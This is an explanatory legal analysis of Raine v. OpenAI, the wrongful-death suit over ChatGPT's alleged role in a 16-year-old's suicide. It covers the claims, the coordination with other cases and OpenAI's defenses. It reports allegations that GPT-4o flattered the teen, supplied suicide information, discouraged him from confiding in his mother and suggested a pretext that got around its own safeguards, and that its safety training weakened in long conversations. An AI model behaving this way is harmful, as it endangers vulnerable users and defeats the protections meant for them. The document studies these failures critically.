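# Raine v. OpenAI: the wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT and Adam Raine

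## The lawsuit and its course through the court

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death lawsuit, in the San Francisco Superior Court, a California trial court, on August 26, 2025. The defendants are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. As of December 2026, the case has no known trial date. Readers in the United States who are in distress or worried about someone else can call or text 988, the national crisis line, at any hour.

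The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though another family had brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous fall. The Raines sue three OpenAI entities: the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that builds and sells ChatGPT, and the subsidiary that owns the underlying technology. They sue Altman personally because, they allege, he sped up the launch of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on when Adam used it. They also sue ten employees and ten investors under the placeholder name "John Doe", which lets them add real names later if they can identify these people from the evidence.

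### Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, as his parents allege it

The fullest account of the parents' case is the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025 to replace the original. The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, that by late fall he was writing to it about his anxiety and low mood, and that in December he confided suicidal thoughts. They also allege that his daily use grew from under an hour in December to nearly four hours by March 2025, and that from January ChatGPT's replies included information about methods of suicide.

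Adam attempted suicide several times in March and April 2025 and told ChatGPT about the attempts. His parents acknowledge that its replies sometimes included crisis resources or suggestions to seek help. They object that the conversations then continued, and that some replies discouraged him from confiding in his mother. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents learned of the conversations when they searched his devices afterward.

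### The seven claims

Edelson PC pleads seven causes of action, or separate grounds on which a court could hold a defendant liable. They overlap considerably, and the parents do not need to win all of them.

| Claim | Whose claim it is | Against whom | What the parents must show, in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict product liability: design defect | Adam's | All defendants | GPT-4o had a defective design, which was a substantial factor in his death |
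| 2. Strict product liability: failure to warn | Adam's | All defendants | Users got no adequate warning of dangers that the makers knew of or could have known of |
| 3. Negligence: design defect | Adam's | All defendants | A reasonably careful company would have designed the product differently |
| 4. Negligence: failure to warn | Adam's | All defendants | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents |
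| 5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law | Adam's | The OpenAI companies only | OpenAI engaged in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Adam lost money |
| 6. Wrongful death | His parents' | All defendants | The defendants' wrongful acts or neglect caused his death |
| 7. Survival action | Adam's | All defendants | Any of the first five claims |

The first four claims apply two legal theories, strict product liability and negligence, to each of two kinds of failing. If a ladder's rung snaps under an ordinary load, an injured buyer suing under strict liability has to prove that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall. The maker can't defend itself by showing that it took great care. In a negligence claim, the buyer has to show that a reasonably careful manufacturer would have acted differently. Strict liability is therefore usually easier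 for the plaintiff to prove, but it applies only to products, and the two sides dispute whether ChatGPT is one. A plaintiff who pleads both theories still has the negligence claims if the strict liability claims fail.

California has two tests for a defective design, and the parents invoke both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. The second weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, which usually leads to an argument about whether a safer alternative was feasible. A 16-year-old's use of ChatGPT for help with geometry homework is easily foreseeable, and the parents argue that Adam's later, more personal conversations were foreseeable too.

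A failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if the product's design was acceptable. Adam's parents argue that warnings about emotional dependence and the limits of ChatGPT's safety features would have let them supervise or stop his use, and would have made Adam more skeptical of the chatbot. They will have to persuade a jury that a warning would have changed what happened.

The fifth claim is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that violate other laws. The Raines cite a section of the state Penal Code that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. They also cite the state's licensing rules for psychologists and a statute that generally requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives mental health treatment. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect providing therapy without a license.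 They also allege that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safeguards often failed. The financial loss supporting this claim is small, a monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription that Adam had paid for since at least January 2025.

The last two claims are wrongful death and a survival action. Adam's parents bring the wrongful-death claim for what they lost when he died. The survival action is the claim Adam could have brought had he lived. His parents pursue it as his successors in interest, meaning the people who inherit his legal rights. It rests only on the wrongs alleged in the first five claims.

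This division determines what money the parents can seek. For wrongful death, they seek compensation for the loss of Adam's love, companionship and support, funeral costs, the value of his help in the household, and the financial support he might have given them as an adult. Through Adam's claims, they seek damages for his pain and suffering before death and his economic losses, as well as punitive damages. Punitive damages require more than carelessness, and the parents allege that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, wording that follows the California statute on such awards. They leave all amounts to be decided at trial.

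They also want a court to order changes to ChatGPT, which may matter more to OpenAI than the damages for a single death. The orders they request would require OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages, and obtain parental consent and provide parental controls for minors;
- end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods, and build in refusals that users cannot get around;
- notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
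- display warnings about psychological dependence, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs also ask for the deletion of models and training data that OpenAI built from conversations with Adam and other minors without appropriate safeguards, but the formal list of remedies at the end does not include this request.

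### From the filing to OpenAI's answer

The parents filed their amended complaint on October 22, 2025, eight weeks after the original. Its clearest additions concern OpenAI's conduct after the suit began. OpenAI had announced parental controls, which the parents call superficial because families have to find them and choose to switch them on. It had also set up an eight-member council on well-being and AI, which they allege includes no expert in suicide prevention. On October 14, Altman had written on X that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. This conduct is relevant to the parents' request for court orders, which requires them to show that the danger continues, and perhaps to their argument for punitive damages. It cannot have contributed to Adam's death, which happened six months earlier.

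That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The parents' lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". It came during discovery, when each side can demand documents and information from the other. California's standard for such demands is broad, requiring only that the material seem reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. OpenAI could argue that people who knew Adam might testify about his state of mind and about the family relationships whose loss his parents seek compensation for. That is a fair reason to look for witnesses, but a much weaker one for asking a grieving family for eulogies. No ruling on the request is known.

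OpenAI filed its answer, the formal response to the complaint, on November 25. The company called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. It gave the court transcripts of Adam's chats under seal, out of public view. In a statement on its approach to mental health litigation, updated on December 17, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. It also promised to seek only information relevant to the case.

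### Coordination with other ChatGPT cases

By then, the plaintiffs in seven newer suits had asked the courts to group the Raines' case with theirs. Their petition, filed on November 14, 2025, sought a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that places similar cases from different counties before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case with its own facts and damages. Of the eight suits, including *Raine*, five were wrongful-death cases and two concerned minors, Adam and a 17-year-old, according to a passage from the petition that appears in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

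The petitioners argued that the cases involved the same defendants, the same product and largely the same legal questions, on which California's appeals courts had given little guidance. They said that separate judges might rule inconsistently and that lawyers would have to repeat work on a vast quantity of electronic records.

Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the petition on January 30, 2026, and granted it on February 3. His decision, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), records that OpenAI and Altman filed a brief in support. Matthew Raine opposed the petition, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. Edelson PC represents both. Judge Murphy did not set out their reasons, but the Raines had reason to stay separate. Their case was the oldest, OpenAI had already answered the complaint,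 and coordination would tie their schedule to cases filed months later.

The order also paused every case until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, no party could file discovery motions or further challenges to the pleadings, the documents that set out each side's claims and defenses. Parties still had to try in good faith to settle disagreements over discovery responses. Judge Murphy took OpenAI's own motion for a stay, due to be heard on February 19, off the calendar because his order had made it moot. OpenAI therefore got what it had asked for on both questions, at least temporarily.

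Judge Murphy's order listed 12 cases, the original eight and four later additions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the number at 13. The extra case is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*. According to a footnote in the order, the petitioners had included it in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court, but the judge had no information that they had given proper notice of it. He left it out and allowed them to raise it with the coordination trial judge.

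The Judicial Council, the policymaking body of California's courts, gave final approval to coordinate an initial 10 cases, according to a March 12 report from Mealey's, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). The proceeding, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (JCCP 5431), is in San Francisco, as Judge Murphy had recommended. The cases share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the other plaintiffs.

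By August 2026 the proceeding was before Judge Ethan P. Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on August 4 that he had approved a team jointly proposed by the plaintiffs' lawyers, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. Such teams normally handle the work that all the cases share, so the Raines' lawyers no longer have sole control over that part of the litigation. Judge Schulman told the lawyers that he expected them to cooperate "without undue disagreement or delay" and warned that he would restructure the team if they did not.

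That appointment is the latest known step as of December 2026. There is no known later order on the pleadings or discovery, and no known sign that Judge Schulman has chosen test cases. These are a few suits that a judge may send to trial first so that both sides can see how juries respond to the evidence. If he chooses them, *Raine* could be among the first to reach a jury or could wait behind others.

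OpenAI also faces a growing number of other suits. On April 29, 2026, the Raines' law firm filed seven in federal court over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Edelson PC (2026). Earlier that month, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit while the California cases proceeded (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on October 14; that same day, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four private suits in San Francisco, which Tech Justice Law expects to join JCCP 5431 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

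## The parents' case: a defective design and missing warnings

The Raines argue that Adam's death resulted from choices OpenAI made in designing GPT-4o, and that the company knew enough about the dangers to warn families. They don't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to harm him. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC describes the death as the predictable result of a product that worked as OpenAI intended.

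### How the design could have caused harm

The argument starts with ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier conversations for use in later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default, and Adam left it on. Most people find this convenient because they don't have to repeat details such as which chemistry course they are taking. The parents allege that GPT-4o also stored Adam's values, beliefs and philosophical leanings, and that replies based on them made him feel ChatGPT understood him better than any person could.

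The parents say GPT-4o's human-like manner strengthened that impression. The model wrote in the first person, expressed sympathy and told Adam it would always be there. It was also sycophantic, tending to agree with users and flatter them, so it was likely to respond to a despairing remark with approval. It often offered to keep talking. The parents allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

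These features are not dangerous in a conversation about geometry, but the parents' claim concerns their combined effect on a 16-year-old in distress. They allege that Adam came to depend on ChatGPT and drew away from his family. They say that when he then asked about suicide, GPT-4o supplied information and encouragement, and nothing in the product ended the conversation or brought in a person.

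OpenAI has conceded a little of this, acknowledging in a post about its aims for ChatGPT that there were rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But it rejects the motive the parents ascribe to it. On August 26, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." The parents infer the motive mostly from the features and from OpenAI's rising valuation. Internal records of what the company measured and rewarded when it trained GPT-4o would be much better evidence.

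### California's two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, the parents argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him suicide instructions in a crisis. They add that consumers expect safety features to keep working during normal use. Jurors would probably find this persuasive if the court let them apply the test. But California courts generally reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that nobody had settled expectations about a product less than three years old.

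Under the risk-benefit test, once plaintiffs show that the design was a cause of the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. The parents allege three defects: OpenAI gave the model conflicting instructions that kept it from recognizing suicide planning, built no automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and added features that maximized engagement.

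The parents' evidence that a safer design was feasible comes mainly from how ChatGPT handles copyrighted material. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, and it once refused Adam's request for an image of a public figure. The parents argue that if OpenAI could build firm refusals for these cases, it could have built them for suicide. The comparison is effective but proves less than they claim. They allege that ChatGPT stops the conversation when it refuses copyrighted material, yet in the image example it turned down one request and invited Adam to make another. This shows that OpenAI could block particular answers, but not that ending whole conversations would be safer for a person in crisis.

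OpenAI's August post offers better support. OpenAI wrote that when it detects users planning to harm other people, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. So human review was technically possible, at least by August 2025. Privacy is a stronger reason not to call the police than not to have a trained person look at a 16-year-old's messages.

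The parents also cite a September 17, 2025, open letter from a group of clinicians. The clinicians recommended that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately state that it is not human and direct the user to someone they trust or to 988. This message would interrupt the conversation without necessarily ending it. It seems easier to defend under a risk-benefit test than the automatic shutdown the parents want, which could leave a suicidal user feeling rejected.

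### Changes to OpenAI's rules

The most serious accusation in the amended complaint is that OpenAI had a rule that would have protected Adam and then removed it. The lawyers made this theory prominent only after the suit began. It does not appear in the introduction to the original *Complaint* (2025), where Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project described OpenAI's Model Spec as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". By October they had dropped that phrase, and they now rely on three documents.

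| Document | The parents' reading | The text |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | ChatGPT should refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep talking | On mental health topics, the model "should not change or quit the conversation" and should encourage users to seek support; it "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
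| Model Spec, February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely urged caution | The model should "never change or quit the conversation"; it still "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

The 2022 text is narrower than the parents' reading. A request for suicide methods would probably fall under it, but a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless hasn't requested inappropriate content. Fortune (2023) similarly described the guidelines as a direction to decline requests for such content. OpenAI used the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* in fine-tuning, extra training that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Fine-tuning can't guarantee the "hard stops" that the parents describe.

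OpenAI also gave a different history in its August post, writing that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. If so, ChatGPT was already responding to distressed users with sympathy more than a year before the alleged switch. This is a defendant's own account, and confirming it would require training records.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is one of the rules that neither users nor outside developers can override. But OpenAI also wrote in the *Model Spec* (2024), "We have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", which could matter a great deal at trial. It added that parts of the document drew on guidance already in use, and in *Introducing the Model Spec* it described the document as future guidelines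 for researchers and AI trainers. The instruction to stay in the conversation therefore can't have shaped GPT-4o at launch unless it was among the older parts. OpenAI could also have used the Model Spec to train later versions of GPT-4o, before or during the months when Adam was a regular user.

The parents are right that the section on disallowed content in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec omits self-harm. OpenAI covered the subject in a chapter called "Take extra care in risky situations", and the parents stress that chapter's instruction to "try" to prevent imminent harm. But the same chapter also has a section headed "Do not encourage self-harm", to which OpenAI (2025) gave its highest level of authority. The instruction never to quit a conversation is a default two levels lower, so the ban takes priority when the two conflict. Often the model can follow both, as in OpenAI's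 sample reply, where it refuses to discuss methods, gives the 988 number and offers to keep listening.

The parents' law firm, Edelson PC, also alleges that OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions and never ask users to clarify their intent, so that it treated each new message as innocent. In the February 2025 version of the instructions, the ban on asking about intent appears under illicit behavior, not self-harm. OpenAI also told the model, elsewhere in the document, to consider context, including a user's history where available. The parents therefore overstate their case when they call the instructions an "unresolvable contradiction".

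The parents' better argument doesn't depend on the ban having disappeared. OpenAI told its model to stay in conversations about suicide, and it has since admitted that the model's safety training can weaken as conversations grow longer. The instruction would therefore keep vulnerable users in long conversations, where the safeguards were least reliable. A written ban on enabling self-harm does little to protect users if the model stops following it after several hundred messages.

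The parents also rely on timing, alleging that after the February revision Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. But his distress was already growing before February, and OpenAI noted in the revision that its models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Edelson PC also gives inconsistent dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in the factual narrative and February 2025 in the first cause of action.

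### What the moderation system flagged

OpenAI's moderation system scores messages and images for the probability that they contain harmful content. The parents use its scores, along with counts of words in the transcripts, to argue that OpenAI could follow Adam's crisis as it developed. They allege that:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT 1,275 times;
- the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%;
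- the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025;
- the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

Edelson PC presents these figures as a record of what OpenAI's systems tracked in real time, but doesn't say who ran the analysis. Anyone with the transcripts could have produced the word counts. The scores could come from OpenAI's logs, or the lawyers might have run Adam's messages after his death through the Moderation API, the version of the software that OpenAI offers to developers. Logs would show that OpenAI's systems had this information while Adam was alive, but a later test would show only what they could have detected.

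The comparison of 1,275 mentions with 213 is probably the figure a jury would remember best, but it is the weakest of them because it doesn't separate encouragement from help. Every referral to a suicide hotline could add to ChatGPT's total. The 377 flags are better evidence. At 300 messages a day, 20 flags a week is only about one message in a hundred, but an account that produces that many self-harm flags should not be hard to pick out. The parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age, and that no safety feature ever ended a conversation, notified them or required a handover to human help.

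The 0% score weakens the claim that OpenAI detected the crisis, because the moderation system apparently detected nothing when it mattered most. The parents reply that the system had months of context by then, and that OpenAI had technology that could analyze whole conversations. But they write that this analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that OpenAI didn't apply it to Adam's chats.

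The same score helps the design-defect claims. The parents cite OpenAI documentation that puts the software's accuracy on self-harm content at up to 99.8%, and a safety feature that misses such an image is arguably defective. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its software had failed to block some content because it underestimated the severity. The parents don't have to prove that OpenAI knew about Adam to establish strict liability, but to get punitive damages they would have to prove conscious disregard, and for that they would have to rely on the earlier flags.

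### The launch of GPT-4o

The parents trace the design's failings to the spring of 2024. They allege that Altman learned Google would unveil a new model on May 14, moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. Citing press reports, they allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They quote an employee who complained that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe, and they note that OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on catastrophic risks from AI, left days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

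This is fairly good evidence of haste, and it is central to the case against Altman personally. Its connection to Adam's death is less clear. The preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks, so giving it more time might have revealed nothing about a teenager's growing reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI also had 11 months between the launch and Adam's death to find and fix problems. The parents need to show that a proper review would have examined long conversations about self-harm. Their best evidence for this is a test that OpenAI published 15 months after the launch.

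### What OpenAI knew, and when

That test is in the system card for GPT-5, the model that became ChatGPT's default in August 2025. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety testing and risks. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o's success rate on self-harm instructions was 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. A failure rate above one in four would be alarming, because people normally use ChatGPT in conversations of several turns.

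The parents write that the system card "suggests" OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts. The gap between the scores may also have other causes, such as harder requests in the longer test. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tested may not have been the one Adam used.

In its August 26 post, OpenAI wrote more plainly that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The parents quote this passage accurately, but their accusation that OpenAI hid a known flaw goes beyond it. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time" and gave no dates. The parents allege that it discovered the flaw either in testing before the launch or in "the ensuing months",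 which could extend past Adam's death on April 11.

OpenAI's knowledge in August 2025 therefore doesn't prove that it knew before April. Test results, emails or user complaints from the earlier period could, and the parents would have to obtain them through discovery. They allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes without direct knowledge.

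The parents may not need that proof for some claims. Under strict liability, it is enough that OpenAI could have known of the danger, and companies can test a chatbot over several turns with existing methods. A negligence claim can also succeed without it if the parents show that a reasonably careful company would have run such tests and told users the results.

However, the parents' use of the August post is a little awkward. They rely on it to show that OpenAI should have warned people, but elsewhere they dismiss the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as a "distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule. They also allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. Plaintiffs can plead alternative theories, but a jury would want to know whether the safeguards weakened over time or were missing from the start.

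The evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk early is stronger for emotional dependence. The conclusion of its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists risks related to "anthropomorphism", or treating the model as if it were human, and "emotional overreliance" among the areas OpenAI hoped others would explore. OpenAI had therefore identified the general danger before Adam's death, but in a technical document that few parents would read. The Raines argue that it owed families prominent notices about dependence, explicit advice against substituting ChatGPT for human relationships, and guidance on monitoring a child's use. In their view, the crisis-line messages made such warnings more necessary by giving a false impression that the product was safe.

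## OpenAI's answer: misuse, terms of use and other causes

In the answer it filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI cites those same crisis-line messages to argue that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to help. It also argues that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT and that he broke OpenAI's rules. The filing was not on the court's website when Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* appeared, so the public knows it mainly through passages that journalists quoted. NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025) includes many of them.

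According to *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, OpenAI and Altman made a general denial, which disputes all the allegations and leaves the parents to prove them. They also pleaded lack of causation, misuse, comparative fault (under which a jury divides responsibility by percentage) and Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content. Defendants routinely plead every defense they might want, even conflicting ones, because they can lose a defense by leaving it out.

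Jay Edelson, the family's lead counsel, called the answer "disturbing". He told NBC News that OpenAI had ignored the family's main allegations, including the rushed launch and the changes to the Model Spec, and had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. He wasn't quite fair about the launch, because OpenAI wrote in the answer that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release. But passing those tests means little here unless they included long conversations.

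### Other causes

OpenAI bases its main argument on causation on Adam's own messages. According to the filing, quoted by Bloomberg Law, he told ChatGPT that he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT". OpenAI also says he reported getting detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform. In his last days and weeks, OpenAI says, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

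The history is the strongest of these points, since a jury could conclude that Adam might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But his parents only have to prove that the product's defects were a substantial factor, not that ChatGPT was the only cause. California's standard jury instructions also tell jurors to compensate an unusually susceptible person in full for the harm a defendant caused. So OpenAI has to persuade the jury that ChatGPT made no real difference, not just that Adam was already vulnerable.

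The timing gives the parents some support. The suicide attempts they describe all took place in March and April 2025, after months of increasingly heavy use. This is consistent with their claim that ChatGPT made Adam worse, but also with Adam using ChatGPT more because he was getting worse for other reasons. Medical records and testimony from people who knew him before September 2024 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

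If Adam could find the same information elsewhere, ChatGPT's information mattered less. This reasonably answers one part of the parents' case, but not their claim that he became dependent on ChatGPT and that its replies discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Another chatbot might do that, unlike an ordinary web page, but OpenAI would need to show what the other platform's replies contained.

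The claim that people ignored Adam is the most painful for the family and probably the least reliable. OpenAI can likely use it, because California's hearsay rule has an exception for a dead person's statements offered against the plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case. But a teenager in despair may believe that nobody has noticed his distress when people have, or when his hints were too faint for anyone to understand. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's replies fed this belief.

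OpenAI attributes the harm partly to the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", an argument that could reduce the damages it owes. For losses such as companionship, a California defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, and jurors can assign shares to people who aren't defendants. If they put 30% on others, OpenAI would owe at most 70% of that part of the award. But the word "obvious" could hurt OpenAI. If Adam's distress was obvious to people who saw him occasionally, the parents can ask why it wasn't obvious to a company whose software, they allege, flagged hundreds of his messages.

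### The "more than 100 times" figure

OpenAI says in its filing, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. That count includes replies with the 988 number and, apparently, suggestions that he talk to someone he trusted.

The family's lawyers gave Adam's account data to The Washington Post, whose analysis found 74 warnings against suicide, according to the Free Press Journal. That number doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's count would include suggestions to speak to a relative, which a count of warnings could easily leave out.

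If the figure is right, it helps OpenAI by showing that ChatGPT had some kind of working safeguard and that Adam received the advice many times. It would rule out the claim that ChatGPT only encouraged him, though the parents don't make that claim in the amended complaint. It would also support OpenAI's argument that the harm came partly from Adam's own "failure to heed warnings".

The count of referrals doesn't show what ChatGPT did the rest of the time. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI spreads the count over roughly nine months of use, or one referral every two or three days. The parents allege that by the end Adam and ChatGPT were exchanging hundreds of messages a day. Given only the total, the referrals could have come mostly in the winter and become rarer as the danger grew, or the reverse, and some could have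 appeared in replies that then supplied harmful information.

The figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and Adam's were often long. A high count also helps the parents in one respect, because each referral ChatGPT gave in response to Adam's distress is a sign that it could detect that distress. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have done more.

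A dated list of the referrals, with the messages before and after each one, would settle most of this. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, citing privacy, and the public has not seen them in full. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day as its answer, OpenAI wrote that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity in a public court, and that it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited openly. It also objected that the original complaint included "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context.

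That is a fair objection to any complaint, since plaintiffs choose their best evidence. It also applies to OpenAI's answer, because the public can't check the context of what OpenAI cites about Adam's history. In December the family decided to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, which suggests that they don't expect the rest to damage their case, though they may have had other reasons.

### Misuse

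OpenAI argues that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It bases this argument on the fact that he got around ChatGPT's protections, in part by giving harmless reasons for his questions. His parents accept that he did this but reply that ChatGPT itself suggested such a reason. "The system told him how to trick it", a lawyer for the family told Rolling Stone, according to NDTV.

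Misuse is a complete defense in California only in extreme cases. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the manufacturer has to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. For example, a screwdriver maker can easily foresee that people will use its product to pry open paint cans, so it can't escape liability just by showing that it didn't intend that use.

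OpenAI will struggle to meet that standard. It had written rules on how its models should respond to users who mention suicide, so it expected some users to do so. Its terms of use forbade people to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which suggests it also expected some users to try. The parents go further and allege, in a passage quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, that OpenAI knew its humanlike features "would endanger minors and other vulnerable users without safety guardrails". They would have to prove that allegation, but they can establish foreseeability without showing that OpenAI actually knew of the danger.

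If ChatGPT did suggest the harmless reason, the misuse defense is even weaker, because OpenAI would be arguing that it couldn't foresee a use its own product had suggested. OpenAI could answer that the suggestion was sensible in itself, because novelists and worried friends have legitimate questions about suicide, and that Adam then lied about his purpose. But that argument is about whether the design struck a reasonable balance, so it belongs under the risk-benefit test, not the misuse defense.

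The transcripts should also show how many of the harmful replies came after Adam gave a false reason for asking. OpenAI can't blame evasion for the others. Before OpenAI filed its answer, *For All Issues So Triable*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, said Adam had routinely evaded the model's safeguards, yet concluded that the alleged facts "do not look good for OpenAI". Its author has repeatedly warned against expanding AI companies' liability, so he had no obvious reason to favor the family.

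Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what OpenAI pays. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juries in strict liability cases to reduce an award by the injured person's share of the fault. Jurors would judge Adam against a reasonably careful 16-year-old, and many would be reluctant to assign much blame to a boy in a mental health crisis. Even so, OpenAI is much more likely to win a reduction by arguing misuse than to defeat the claims outright.

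### The terms of use

The terms of use are a contract that people accept by using ChatGPT. Adam used it under two versions. OpenAI (2024) put one into force on January 31, 2024, and replaced it with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) on December 11. The second version was already in effect when he opened a paid account in January 2025, a date given in a New York Times story that the Oman Observer republished. Besides the ban on bypassing safeguards, OpenAI relies on three provisions:

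- Users under 18 need the consent of a parent or guardian.
- Users may not use ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm".
- Users accept that they use it "at your sole risk" and will not rely on its output as their only source of truth or factual information.

Edelson said that OpenAI was accusing Adam of violating its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". This is a good reply to the claim that Adam broke the self-harm rule. The passage of OpenAI's answer quoted by PC Gamer shows that this rule comes from the company's separate usage policies, which its terms require users to follow. The policies dated October 29, 2025, came too late to apply to Adam, but those in force when he used ChatGPT told people not to use it to harm themselves or others, and gave promoting suicide or self-harm as an example. A request for methods probably breaks that rule, but a message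 from a teenager who says he wants to die probably doesn't, and OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to respond to such messages.

OpenAI also says Adam should not have been using ChatGPT without his parents' consent, as Euronews (2025) reported. But the company allowed users as young as 13 and had no parental controls until after the Raines sued. A company can still foresee that teenagers will break a rule it makes little effort to enforce.

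The provision on reliance is mostly irrelevant. It protects OpenAI when someone acts on a factual error by ChatGPT, and the Raines don't complain that ChatGPT's information was inaccurate. OpenAI also cites a warning on its FAQ page to verify output independently, but that warning would have done nothing to protect a suicidal user.

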